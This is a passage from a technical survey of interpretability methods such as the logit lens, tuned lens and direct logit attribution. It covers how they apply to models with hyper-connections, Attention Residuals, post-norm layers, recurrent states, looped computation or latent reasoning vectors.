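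Integrating the gradient of the stand-in works better. At $\tau = 0.01$, the full integral gives −4, because the stand-in replaces the jump with a steep slope that the path crosses. But that slope takes up only about 15% of the path, so a sum over five equally spaced points mostly misses it and gives −0.9.

### Selected positions, written words and outside tools

In top-k sparse attention, a scoring function picks the $k$ earlier positions that a token may read, and all others get a weight of exactly zero. An excluded position contributes no gradient through that layer, whereas saturation in ordinary attention still leaves a small one. A gradient method would therefore give no credit to a sentence that a slight change in the scores would have included. A possible remedy, based on Kramár and colleagues' fix for softmax saturation, is to redo the selection with the patched vector and use gradients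 only from that point on. This would still treat selections in later layers as fixed.

Each token in a written chain of thought is a discrete choice. Earlier internal vectors can affect the answer through attention, which is differentiable, and through the choice of words, which is not. Suppose a model starts its reasoning with "multiply" 90% of the time and "add" otherwise, and its answer is always correct after "multiply" and never after "add". A patch that makes both words equally likely reduces accuracy from 90% to 50%. A gradient taken on a finished transcript that starts with "multiply" does not include this effect, because the word is already fixed.

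Although each sampled word is a jump, the average accuracy over many samples changes smoothly with the probabilities. The score-function estimator, which is common in reinforcement learning, uses this fact:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla\log p(\text{text})\big],$$

where $R$ is the result, here 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. (If $R$ also depends on the patched vector directly, its own derivative adds another term.) In the example, the derivative with respect to the difference between the two words' logits is $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$. The patch lowers that difference from 2.2 to 0, so the linear estimate is a drop of 20 percentage points, half the true drop of 40. The estimator has removed the jump, but the error from extrapolating a local slope remains. For long texts, it also needs many samples, because the derivative adds up noise from every token. And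 it does not apply if the model always picks its most likely token, since there are then no probabilities over texts to average.

Another surrogate feeds the model a weighted blend of the word embeddings, here 90% "multiply" and 10% "add". This gives a derivative from a single run, but such blends never appeared in training, and the model may respond to them differently than to either word. Integrated gradients on text carries the same risk, because its path also runs through blended embeddings.

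Tool calls run part of the computation outside the model. A calculator or search engine returns text, and gradient methods handle that text like any other part of the prompt. In retrieval, the similarity scores between the query and the documents may have derivatives, but the choice of documents does not. One could train a network to imitate the tool and differentiate through that network, but the gradient would then describe the imitation, including its mistakes. It is usually simpler to patch the model, let it send a new query, and compare the answers. If the tool is a live service, its results may change between runs for unrelated reasons, so the comparison also needs repeated runs without the patch.

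## Models with several streams or with attention over earlier layers

Direct logit attribution and the logit lens assume that every block adds its output, with a weight of 1, to a single vector. Two of the largest open-weight models of 2026 work differently. DeepSeek-V4 keeps four vectors at each token position and mixes them from layer to layer. Kimi K3 gives each layer a weighted mix of earlier outputs, with weights that depend on the text.

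*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, and V4-Flash, with 284 billion. Both use manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC). *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that is built on two designs, one of which is Attention Residuals. The table also shows how each model forms the vector that goes to the output matrix. The details come from Raschka, who documents the architectures of open models, and from Su's *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026).

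| Model | Design | How the model forms its output vector |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, V4-Flash | mHC, four streams | A separate learned head combines the streams |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | A faster version of mHC, four streams | Weights computed by the last feed-forward part combine the streams |
| Kimi K3 | Attention Residuals, eight groups of layers | A last softmax-weighted mix of up to nine vectors |

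Other developers have adopted related designs. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, GLM-5.3-Flash has four mHC streams. Tencent's Hy4-preview has four streams that never mix, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next combines four branches through learned gates. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes another model with Attention Residuals. Raschka points out that the released weights of Moonshot's earlier Kimi Linear use ordinary addition, and that the version with Attention Residuals was a separate experiment.

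### Hyper-connections

A model with hyper-connections stores $n$ streams as the rows of a matrix $X_l$. Each attention part and each feed-forward part has its own connections, so in this section $F_l$ stands for one part and not for a whole block. The update is

$$X_{l+1} = H_l^{\text{res}} X_l + (H_l^{\text{post}})^{\top} F_l\big(H_l^{\text{pre}} X_l\big).$$

The $n$ read weights in $H^{\text{pre}}$ combine the streams into one vector of the usual size, which the part processes. The $n$ write weights in $H^{\text{post}}$ determine how much of the result is added to each stream. The $n \times n$ mixer matrix $H^{\text{res}}$ replaces each stream with a combination of all the streams. With one stream and every weight equal to 1, this is the standard residual update. The model computes all three sets of weights from the current streams, so they differ between tokens.

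The first condition that He and colleagues set for a clean running sum was that the skip path carry the vector unchanged. An unrestricted mixer violates this condition, and the product of many such mixers can amplify the streams. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that training with unrestricted mixers was often numerically unstable. In mHC, each mixer must be doubly stochastic, which means that its entries are non-negative and every row and column sums to 1. Such a matrix cannot increase the total size of the streams, and neither can a product of such matrices, because it is also doubly stochastic.

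Suppose the model in the Paris and Rome example has two streams. It copies the embedding into both, and the blocks compute the same outputs as in the original example. Before the model adds block 2's output, a mixer replaces each stream with 75% of itself plus 25% of the other.

| Step | Stream 1 | Stream 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Block 1 writes (0, 2) with weights 1.5 and 0.5 | (1, 4) | (1, 2) | (1, 3) |
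| Mixing | (1, 3.5) | (1, 2.5) | (1, 3) |
| Block 2 writes (3, −1) with weights 0.5 and 1.5 | (2.5, 3) | (5.5, 1) | (4, 2) |

The last column matches the running sum of the single-stream model.

### The average of the streams is still a running sum

Let $m_l$ be the average of the $n$ streams. Because every column of the mixer sums to 1, mixing moves content between streams without changing the total. The average therefore changes only when a part writes:

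$$m_{l+1} = m_l + w_l\,F_l\big(H_l^{\text{pre}}X_l\big), \qquad w_l = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H^{\text{post}}_{l,i}.$$

When the streams start as copies of the embedding $e$, their final average is $e + \sum_l w_l F_l$, which is the standard sum with a weight $w_l$ on each $F_l$. In DeepSeek-V4 the weight lies between 0 and 2 and varies with the token, so researchers have to record it while the model runs.

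However, each part of the model, including V4's output head, reads its own combination of the streams, which need not be the average. In the example, a head that weights both streams equally gets (4, 2) and predicts Paris with a probability of 88%. A head that reads only stream 1 gets (2.5, 3) and predicts Rome with a probability of 62%.

An exact split for the actual head is still possible. Write $r$ for the row of weights with which the head combines the streams. Applying the update rule through all $L$ parts gives

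$$r X_{L+1} = \rho_0\, e + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \rho_l F_l, \qquad \rho_l = r\,H^{\text{res}}_{L}\cdots H^{\text{res}}_{l+1}\,(H^{\text{post}}_l)^{\top}.$$

Each $\rho_l$ is a single number, the weight with which part $l$'s output reaches the head after all the later mixing. Direct logit attribution therefore still works if we multiply each component's score by the $\rho$ of its part. For the head that reads only stream 1, $\rho$ is $0.75 \times 1.5 + 0.25 \times 0.5 = 1.25$ for block 1 and 0.5 for block 2. The blocks' contributions to Paris's lead over Rome change from −2 and +4 to −2.5 and +2, which add up to the actual lead of −0.5.

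DeepSeek-V4's read, write and mixing weights are never negative. If the head's weights are also non-negative, so is every $\rho_l$, and the connections can strengthen or weaken a component's push towards a word but cannot reverse it. The split also treats all these weights as fixed, so it leaves out any effect a component has on the output by changing how later parts read, write and mix. Attribution graphs similarly leave out changes in attention patterns.

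### How closely the mixers meet the constraint

DeepSeek-V4 obtains its mixers with the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm. It exponentiates each entry of a raw matrix to make it positive, divides every column by its sum, and then divides every row by its sum. It repeats the two divisions 20 times. Because the rows are divided last, they sum to 1 apart from rounding, but the columns sum to 1 only approximately. The running sum for the average depends on the column sums.

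The algorithm can converge slowly when the mixer is close to the identity matrix. Suppose the exponentiated matrix has the rows (1, 0.1) and (0.001, 1). After 20 rounds, the columns still sum to 0.983 and 1.017, so mixing shifts the average by 0.85% of the difference between the two streams. That shift is small for one mixer, but V4-Flash has 86, and *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (Liu, Zhang and Li, 2026) notes that such errors can accumulate across layers. The weights $\rho_l$ avoid the problem because they use the mixers the model applied, whatever their columns sum to.

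### Lenses and patches with four streams

The logit lens decodes one vector, but this model has four after each layer. One could decode their average, each stream separately, or the combination that the output head would form. The last option is closest to the original meaning of the logit lens, which is what the model would output if the later parts wrote nothing. The later mixers would still mix the streams, so the vector to decode is $r\,H^{\text{res}}_L\cdots H^{\text{res}}_l X_l$. This formula uses the mixers from the full run, although they would be slightly different if the later parts wrote nothing.

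In the example, the choice of vector changes the reading. After block 1, the lens gives Rome 95% from stream 1, 73% from stream 2, and 88% from the average.

A tuned lens could learn to combine the streams, but it would need a larger matrix. In V4-Flash, where each stream has 4,096 dimensions, a map from all four streams to one output vector has about 67 million entries per layer, compared with 17 million for a single stream. The Jacobian lens would need no additional backward passes, because each pass starts from one coordinate of the final vector and yields its derivatives with respect to all four streams. The read, write and mixing weights come from smooth functions, so they don't add jumps like those caused by expert selection.

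Researchers using activation patching must also choose whether to replace one stream or all four. Replacing one leaves the original content in the other three, so a small effect may only mean that another stream holds the same information. Replacing all four corresponds to an ordinary patch of the residual stream.

### How DeepSeek-V4-Flash uses its streams

How much these choices matter depends on what the streams contain and how strongly they mix. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this in V4-Flash on 512 passages of web text in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*. Each of the model's 43 layers has two parts that read from and write to the streams, giving 86 sites in total.

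They calculated the effective number of streams at a site as $1/\sum_i p_i^2$, where $p_i$ is stream $i$'s share of the read or write weights. The measure is 4 if all streams have equal shares and 1 if a single stream has all the weight. Shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give 1.9. The effective number averaged 2.0 for reading and 1.8 for writing.

The streams with the largest read weights changed with depth. They were streams 0 and 1 at 32 of the 44 sites in layers 0 to 21, and streams 2 and 3 at 36 of the 42 sites in layers 22 to 42. At 38% of sites, a part wrote mainly to a different stream from the one it mainly read. The streams also pointed in different directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.40 between them after the first layer. A plain average of the streams is a poor stand-in for what the next part reads, because it gives equal weight to streams that the part may largely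 ignore.

Even when the effective number of streams is two, the others can still affect performance. Zhao and colleagues kept only the largest weights for each token at every site and rescaled them to preserve the sum. Perplexity rose by less than 3% when they kept three weights, but by 12% for reading and 14% for writing when they kept two. Keeping only two write weights reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, from 96% to 58%, but hardly affected accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. A lens that decodes only the dominant streams could therefore miss content that matters for multi-step calculation.

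The mixers behaved differently in the two halves of the network. Without retraining the model, Zhao and colleagues replaced the mixers with the identity matrix, which stops all exchange between streams.

| Change to the mixers | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|
| Identity in layers 22–42 | 1.9% |
| Identity in layers 0–21 | 41.4% |
| Identity in all layers | 42.3% |
| Average over many tokens in layers 0–21 | 0.2% |

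In the second half, the model behaves almost as if it had four separate running sums, each with its own write weights. A lens applied to one late stream decodes something close to an ordinary subtotal. The late mixers still matter for exact attribution, however. Their average distance from the identity implies that a stream takes about 1.8% of its content from the other streams at each site. If every site mixed at that rate, only about half of what a stream held at layer 22 would have stayed in that stream throughout. In practice, much of the mixing happens at a few sites.

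The 41% rise shows that the trained model depends on its early mixers, but its other weights had adapted to those mixers during training, so a model trained without mixing might still perform well. Hy4-preview's developers left the mixing out altogether.

In the last row of the table, the early mixers did nearly as well when they no longer responded to the token, so treating them as fixed in the formula for $\rho_l$ probably adds little error to attribution. Zhao and colleagues did not run the same test on the read and write weights.

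### Dominant and redundant streams in smaller models

Other models may not share V4-Flash's changing pattern of dominance. Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026) studied hyper-connection models with 120 and 360 million parameters. According to Zhao and colleagues' summary of the results, a single stream dominated reading and writing and contained most of the interpretable features. The streams start as identical copies, and making them differ at the start of training reduced this concentration. In such models, decoding the dominant stream might be enough.

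Mixers close to the identity are more common. Liu and colleagues trained three versions of a 28-layer model with 0.75 billion parameters, one using mHC and two using variants that meet the constraint exactly. In all three, a stream typically kept at least 90% of its own content at each mixing step. The similarity between streams also changed with depth in much the same way as in a version whose mixers were fixed at the identity.

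Liu and colleagues suggest that the constraint discourages mixing. A doubly stochastic mixer preserves the average of the streams but tends to shrink the differences between them. In the extreme case, a mixer whose entries are all 1/4 replaces every stream with the average. A model can avoid losing those differences by keeping its mixers near the identity, where training starts. This may explain the late layers of V4-Flash, but the early layers show that mixers do not always stay near the identity.

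*Ablate and Rescue* trains an mHC model with 781 million parameters and four streams, and tests whether similar streams can replace each other. Each test sets two streams to zero at one layer and measures the KL divergence from the model's normal output. It then restores one of the two streams and measures how much the divergence falls. The read, write and mixing weights keep their original values throughout.

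In the middle layers, the streams fell into two groups, with similar content within each group. Restoring stream 0 while stream 2 stayed at zero removed 81% of the divergence, and the reverse removed 75%, so each could largely replace the other. Streams 1 and 3 were less interchangeable, since restoring stream 3 removed 82% but restoring stream 1 removed only 67%. High similarity between two streams therefore doesn't justify decoding just one of them.

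Two features of the experiment limit what one can infer about large models. As with any zero ablation, the zeros themselves may cause part of the damage. The model was also weak, passing the researchers' knowledge check on only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts, so they measured changes in its whole output distribution instead of its accuracy.

In *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning*, Oldenburg, de Kam and colleagues (2026) applied the logit lens to each stream separately. They took OLMo-2-1B, an ordinary transformer, froze its weights, and trained only new connections between four streams. On prompts that the model completed with high confidence, the lens showed no sign that the streams had specialised. When they disabled one stream at a time, the stream that mattered most varied with the prompt. Fixing the mixers at the identity slightly improved the test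 loss, from 1.35 to 1.33.

This is weak evidence about models such as DeepSeek-V4, because OLMo's layers had learned to read from and write to a single stream before the researchers added the other three. All four streams therefore probably inherited its coordinates. A model trained with four streams from the start has more freedom to use them differently.

### Attention Residuals

Attention Residuals keep vectors of the ordinary size but replace the fixed weights of 1. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, argue that the standard running sum grows with depth, so that each layer's contribution makes up less and less of it. Their design lets every part choose how much of each earlier output to read. If $o_0$ is the embedding and $o_i$ is the output of part $i$, the input to part $t$ is

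$$h_t = \sum_{i<t} \alpha_{t,i}\, o_i, \qquad \alpha_{t,i} = \frac{\exp\big(q_t\cdot \mathrm{RMSNorm}(o_i)\big)}{\sum_{j<t}\exp\big(q_t\cdot \mathrm{RMSNorm}(o_j)\big)}.$$

Each part $t$ has a learned query vector $q_t$, which is the same for every token. The weights are positive and sum to 1, and they depend on the text because the outputs $o_i$ do. This mechanism reads from earlier layers at the same token position, unlike ordinary attention, which reads from other positions.

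*Depth Memory* (2026) notes that the full version has to keep every earlier output in memory. Kimi K3 reduces this memory use by dividing the layers into groups (its developers call them blocks). Within a group, outputs add up as in a standard transformer. Each part reads a weighted mix of the embedding, the sums of the completed groups and the unfinished sum of its own group. K3 has 93 layers in eight groups, so each mix combines at most nine vectors. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, a group covers four transformer blocks.

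### The output still splits exactly

After the last layer, K3 forms one more mix, with a query of its own. Write $\alpha_g$ for the final weight of group $g$. The output vector is

$$h_{\text{final}} = \alpha_0\, e + \sum_g \alpha_g \sum_{i\in g} o_i.$$

If we freeze the weights and the normalisation divisor at their values from the run, each logit is again a sum of one score per component. The only change to direct logit attribution is that each component's score is multiplied by $\alpha_g$, which is the same for all components in a group.

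In the full version, freezing the weights is harmless when a researcher sets a single part's output to zero in the final mix and a final RMSNorm follows. If the researcher recomputes the weights instead, the scores of the other outputs stay the same, so their weights all change by the same factor. The RMSNorm cancels that factor, so both methods give the same result, provided that the researcher recomputes the RMSNorm's divisor.

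This does not work when layers form groups, as in K3. Removing one component's output changes its group's sum and therefore the group's score. The group's weight then rises or falls relative to the other groups, which affects every component in the group. A component can therefore matter because it makes its group's sum match the final query, even if its own vector does not make any particular word more likely.

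Su separates these two effects for small changes. Let $M$ be the quantity of interest, $g$ its gradient with respect to the mix $h$, and $z_i$ the score of vector $o_i$ before the softmax. Then

$$\nabla_{o_i} M = \alpha_i\, g + \alpha_i\,\langle g,\, o_i - h\rangle\,\nabla_{o_i} z_i.$$

The first term is the effect of $o_i$ with the weights frozen, and the second is its effect through changes in the weights. The second term is large when a small change in $o_i$ strongly affects its score and $o_i$ differs from the mix in a way that matters for $M$. Comparing the two terms would show how much a frozen split leaves out. The formula covers only one mix. The total effect of $o_i$ also includes its contributions to the inputs of all later parts.

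Only a small part of each vector directly affects the attention weights. Su found in K3's released parameters that the model has 186 active queries, which span at most 186 of the space's 7,168 dimensions. A change at right angles to all the queries can alter the attention weights only by changing a vector's length. Researchers who add a steering vector to K3 could use this to check whether it works through its content or by changing which earlier layers the later ones read.

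Direct effects may be misleading about early layers. In a model with 0.5 billion parameters and eight groups, Su measured how widely the final mix spreads its weights, using an entropy-based count that equals 9 when all nine vectors have equal weight. The average was 3.6, so some groups had little direct influence on the output. Later parts of the model have their own queries and may still give those groups large weights. In a related design that computes the scores from only 64 of the vectors' 1,024 coordinates, the count rose to 5.5 and the loss was slightly lower. Each group's share of the direct effect therefore depends partly on a design choice that has little effect on the loss.

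### No single vector for a lens to read

In a standard transformer, the running sum that the logit lens decodes is also the input to the next block, but with Attention Residuals, the next block receives a different vector.

Suppose the toy model has a third block, so that three vectors are available before it runs: the embedding (1, 1), block 1's output (0, 2) and block 2's output (3, −1). Block 3 reads them with weights of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, which gives (0.5, 1.5). Decoding this input gives Rome a probability of 73%. The final mix has its own query and weights the same three vectors by 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, which gives (2, 0). Decoding that gives Paris a probability of 88%. Block 3 therefore receives mainly content that favours Rome, although the model would answer Paris if it stopped before block 3.

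A lens should use the final query to show what the model would predict if it stopped early, and part $t$'s own input to show what part $t$ receives. In a heatmap of the parts' inputs, a word can vanish and return a layer later even though no component erased or rewrote it, because neighbouring parts have different queries.

There is also less reason to expect the output matrix to decode the inputs correctly, because nostalgebraist's argument that skip connections keep coordinates similar applies at most within a group. An output with almost no weight in the final mix could use any coordinates that the later parts can read. The logit lens should therefore work best on groups with a large final weight.

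A Jacobian lens could avoid the choice between the two vectors. It would average, over many texts, the derivative of the final vector with respect to each output $o_i$. This derivative includes the effect of $o_i$ on every later part that reads it, as well as the resulting changes in the weights. The lens would show what one layer contributed, but not everything the model holds at that depth.

Su studied which earlier outputs the models read, but did not decode those outputs into words, so it is still unknown how well any lens works on a model with Attention Residuals. Kimi K3's weights are public, but the model is very large. Su also trained and released models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, which are more practical for a first test.

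## Post-norm, recurrent, looped and skip-free models

Hyper-connections and Attention Residuals change how a model combines the outputs of its layers. Other designs depart from the plain running sum by rescaling it after every addition, carrying information in a second memory, or running the same blocks many times. A few experimental networks have no skip connections.

### Normalising the sum or the block's output

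Post-norm placement normalises the stream itself after each addition. The original transformer and BERT, Google's 2018 model for analysing text, use it. OLMo 2 and recent Gemma models instead normalise each part's output before adding it. If $F_l$ is one attention or feed-forward part, the two updates are

$$h_{l+1} = \mathrm{Norm}\big(h_l + F_l(h_l)\big) \ \text{(post-norm)}, \qquad h_{l+1} = h_l + \mathrm{Norm}\big(F_l(h_l)\big) \ \text{(output norm)}.$$

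Post-norm breaks He and colleagues' second condition, that no operation acts on the vector after the addition. Each normalisation rescales everything that earlier parts wrote. For RMSNorm without its learned scale, with $\sigma_l$ as the divisor after part $l$, the final vector is

$$h_{L+1} = \frac{h_1}{\sigma_1\sigma_2\cdots\sigma_L} + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{F_l(h_l)}{\sigma_l\cdots\sigma_L}.$$

Suppose the blocks in the Paris and Rome example still write (0, 2) and (3, −1), and the normalizations after them divide by 2.24 and 2.45. Both divisors apply to block 1, so its contribution to Paris's lead shrinks from −2 to −0.37. Only the second applies to block 2, whose contribution shrinks from +4 to +1.63. In a pre-norm model, one final divisor would shrink both contributions by the same factor.

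In a post-norm model, direct logit attribution still gives scores that add up, but researchers have to freeze a normalization divisor after every sublayer instead of one at the end. BERT-base has 24 of these divisors. According to Belrose and colleagues, the logit lens and the tuned lens suit mainly pre-norm models, whose updates are more clearly iterative. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) say it is unclear whether a post-norm model can be viewed as refining a prediction step by step. Decomposing the attention computation was less of a problem, and Ferrando and colleagues adapted their method for pre-norm models from one that other researchers had developed for post-norm attention.

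With the output norm, the sum stays intact, and each part contributes its normalised output. But the norm acts on the combined output of a layer's attention heads, so each head's contribution depends on the others. Suppose one head writes (3, 0) and another writes (0, 4). RMSNorm divides their sum by 3.54, so the first head adds 0.85 to Paris's score. If we remove the second head, the divisor falls to 2.12 and the first head adds 1.41, although it still writes (3, 0). Ablating one head therefore also changes the contributions of the other heads in its layer.

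### A second memory in state-space models

Mamba and RWKV replace attention with a recurrent state, a memory of fixed size that each block updates at every token. In simplified form, a Mamba block computes

$$s_t = A_t s_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t s_t + D_t x_t,$$

where $x_t$ comes from the stream at token $t$, $s_t$ is the state, and $y_t$ determines what the block adds to the stream. These models keep the residual connections between blocks, so the formulas for the logit lens and the tuned lens apply without changes.

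Paulo and colleagues trained tuned lenses on three Mamba models with 790 million to 2.8 billion parameters and on a 3-billion-parameter RWKV model. As in transformers, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved steadily with depth. The logit lens did especially badly in Mamba's early layers, where it mostly returns the input token because Mamba, like GPT-2, uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens.

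Both lenses read only the stream, but Paulo and colleagues also showed that the state can carry an instruction. They took the difference between an RWKV model's states for "Use French" and "Write in English", and added half of it to the state just before the model's response. The model then wrote its story about dogs in French. They added the vector only once, whereas steering through the stream usually means adding one at every token.

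Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, built a Jacobian lens for the state. It averages the derivatives of the final vectors with respect to $s_t$ instead of the stream vector. They tested it on the six prompt sets that Gurnee and colleagues used, and scored how highly each lens ranked the known intermediate concept at its best block. A score of 1 means the lens always ranked the concept first. The table gives five of the six results for the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2.

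| Prompts | Stream | State | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step facts | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 |
| Order of operations | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| Misspelled words | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 |
| Word association | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 |

One prompt was a question about what borders the state that contains the Space Needle. At block 28, the state lens ranked "Seattle" first from the word "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the stream, "Seattle" fell out of the top 100 at every block while the model processed "its northern border", then returned at the last token. Someone who looked only at the stream would conclude that the model had dropped the city and later recovered it. By contrast, in a question about the month whose birthstone is the emerald, "May" became readable in the stream but never entered the state lens's top 100.

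Wang and Reid also gave the models lists of 80 words and counted how many earlier words a lens ranked in its top five at any block. The state lens found 7.5 on average in Mamba-1 and 6.7 in Mamba-2, while the stream of Pythia-2.8B, a transformer of similar size, gave 2.1. A transformer can use attention to look up earlier words at their own positions, so the lower count does not mean that Pythia remembers less. The count also depends on how many blocks they read. In Mamba-1, it rose from 0.3 to 7.5 when they read all 63 blocks instead of a subset.

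Editing the concepts worked less well than reading them. When Wang and Reid swapped the intermediate concept in both the stream and the state, the three Mamba models they tested gave the matching answer to 6 or 7 of 90 two-step questions. Pythia did so for 5. This is partly because the models were weak, as none answered more than 27 of the questions correctly without an edit. A modified edit that always pushes towards the new concept made the models name it far more often, in 333 of 335 trials on Mamba-2 compared with 114 for the swap. But on two-step questions, it often made the models answer with the concept itself, such as "Newton" when the question asked for Newton's first name. On Mamba-3, this edit produced the right answer to 16 questions when applied to the state alone and to none when applied to both the state and the stream.

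### Looped models

A looped model runs the same blocks several times before it predicts a token. Huginn, a research model with 3.5 billion parameters, has two opening blocks, a repeated core of four blocks, and two closing blocks called the coda. With 16 passes through the core, a token goes through 68 blocks. At the start of each pass, a linear map combines the core's output from the previous pass with the output of the opening blocks, so no skip connection carries the residual stream unchanged from one pass to the next.

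A lens can give different answers after different blocks of a loop even when the model has settled into a repeating cycle. Suppose a loop has two blocks that each swap the coordinates in the Paris and Rome example. The stream then alternates between (1, 3) and (3, 1), and on every pass the logit lens shows Rome after the first block and Paris after the second. A heatmap of these readings would wrongly suggest that the model hasn't settled. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) reports similar behavior in many real looped models, where each layer of the loop converges to its own fixed point and the stream ends up following a closed cycle.

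Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, saw large swings of this kind in Huginn when they asked it questions such as "What is (9 + 8) * 2?" and told it to answer without written steps. The logit lens mostly showed numbers after the first three blocks of the core, but words such as "unity" and "friendships" after the fourth. They then used a coda lens, which runs the two closing blocks before the output matrix. It decoded the same fourth-block vector as "6", "5", "1", "7" and "2", but the first block's output as words such as "answer" and "clarification". The coda normally receives only the fourth block's output, which probably explains why it cannot decode the others.

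To look for unwritten reasoning, Lu and colleagues took 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly and tracked the ranks of the intermediate and final results, using the best block for each lens. If the model calculated step by step, the intermediate result should rise first. Instead, both rose within the first few passes, with the final result ahead. This is weak evidence against step-by-step calculation, because an intermediate result could be present in a form that neither lens decodes. On grade-school mathematics problems, accuracy without written steps rose only from 3.1% with 4 passes to 4.9% with 32, compared with at least 24.9% when Huginn wrote out its reasoning.

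Training strongly affects where a looped model is readable. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* compares Huginn with Ouro-2.6B, which runs all 48 of its blocks four times. During training, Ouro applied the output matrix at the end of every loop, whereas Huginn applied it only after the coda. The table shows how often the logit lens's top token matched the one the model went on to write.

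| Model and position | Match with the written token |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B (not looped), layers 8–40 | at most 9% |
| Ouro, inside a loop | 1–7% |
| Ouro, at the end of a loop | 64–71% |
| Huginn, throughout most of the repeated core | 15–25% |
| Huginn, after the coda | 63% |

The paper attributes Huginn's moderate readability to training with a varying number of passes, which pushes the vectors at every depth towards a form that the output matrix can decode. It also reports that, within each pass, the logit lens gave the written token the most probability after the last block of the core, where Lu and colleagues found nonsense. The two studies used different prompts (chat and arithmetic) and measured different things, so it is unclear which position in Huginn's loop is generally the most readable.

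A Jacobian lens aimed at Ouro's final vector showed only punctuation in the first three loops. Lenses aimed at the end of each loop worked much better. For "The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", they showed words such as "footwear" in the first loop and "Italy" from the second onwards. The average Jacobian could carry "Italy" to the end of the same loop but not into the next. The paper's explanation is that each loop translates its result into output coordinates, and the next loop re-encodes it nonlinearly. Each loop tended to rebuild the original concept after an edit, so edits had to cover all the remaining loops.

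In Huginn, a concept such as "Tokyo" stayed readable from the second or third pass to the last, as long as the lens was aimed no more than about two passes ahead. Two interventions showed that the model keeps recomputing the concept rather than storing it. When the researchers cut off the opening blocks' output from pass 8 onwards, the answer's median rank went from 11 to 2,749 within one pass, then to about 40,000, which is chance level. When they replaced that output with the one for a different prompt, the model gave the other prompt's answer in all 30 tests, even when the replacement began at pass 12 of 16.

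It is disputed whether looped models take more passes on harder problems. In a few selected prompts to Ouro, the answer to an easy question about Paris was readable after one loop, while the answer to 47 + 38 settled only in the fourth. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) read the direct outputs of eight looped models after each pass and found that harder problems did not change how the models settled. In most of them, the token was largely settled by the first or second pass, although in Huginn it settled gradually.

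Reading the same position in every pass avoids mistaking the cycle for progress. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) does this by applying the logit lens only after complete passes. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) treats each pass through a layer as a separate position with its own tuned-lens correction. For the Jacobian lens, fitting one pass may be enough, because two Huginn lenses aimed at the ends of different passes had a cosine similarity of 0.9991 at matching positions.

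### Vectors in place of written reasoning

Latent-reasoning models also repeat their computation, but between tokens. The model feeds one of its own vectors back in as the next input, instead of a word it has generated. CODI, a method for training such models, gives the model six of these vectors before it answers.

*Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, a research post, examined how a CODI model solves three-step math problems. The logit lens showed intermediate results, though not perfectly, and the model stored the two intermediate values in the third and fifth vectors. Patching confirmed this, since replacing a vector with one from a problem that had the same intermediate value did not affect accuracy, while a vector from a problem with a different value changed the answer as expected. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) likewise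 found that intermediate values became readable across the latent positions in two- and three-step problems.

The blog post *latent reasoning sprint 1 tuned lens and logit lens on codi* reports that, surprisingly, a lens trained on CODI's latent vectors did worse than one trained on ordinary text. It suggests that the latent vectors stay close to the coordinates of text tokens, which would explain why the logit lens works on CODI. But the post describes a lens trained on only 500 problems, so too little training data could also explain the result. Its sequel, *latent reasoning sprint 2 token based signals and linear 9*, adds that a tuned lens trained on CODI failed on vectors from outside CODI, which suggests that the two kinds of vector do differ.

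### Networks without skip connections

Networks without skip connections show how much of the shared coordinate system depends on those connections. *Residual Alignment* (Li and Papyan, 2024) studied image classifiers by computing the Jacobian $J_i$ of each block, excluding the skip connection, and taking its singular value decomposition, $J_i = U_i S_i V_i^{\top}$. The columns of $V_i$ are the input directions the block responds to, the columns of $U_i$ are the directions it writes the response in, and the singular values in $S_i$ are the strengths of the response.

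If blocks $i$ and $j$ use the same main directions, $U_j^{\top} J_i V_j$ has large entries only on its diagonal. Li and Papyan found this pattern between almost all pairs of blocks in trained residual networks, but not in untrained ones. The main input and output directions also matched, and each image's vector moved through the network in roughly equal steps along a straight line. When they removed the skip connections, the alignment between blocks disappeared.

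This supports nostalgebraist's idea that skip connections encourage layers to share coordinates. A 24-layer comparison in *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) is consistent with this, since a weight pattern aligned with the identity matrix appeared only with skip connections. But Li and Papyan compared networks with just eight blocks, because 16-block networks without skip connections failed to train, and they did not test transformers. The Jacobians also describe different computations, because a block without a skip connection has to pass on everything that later blocks need instead of only computing a change.

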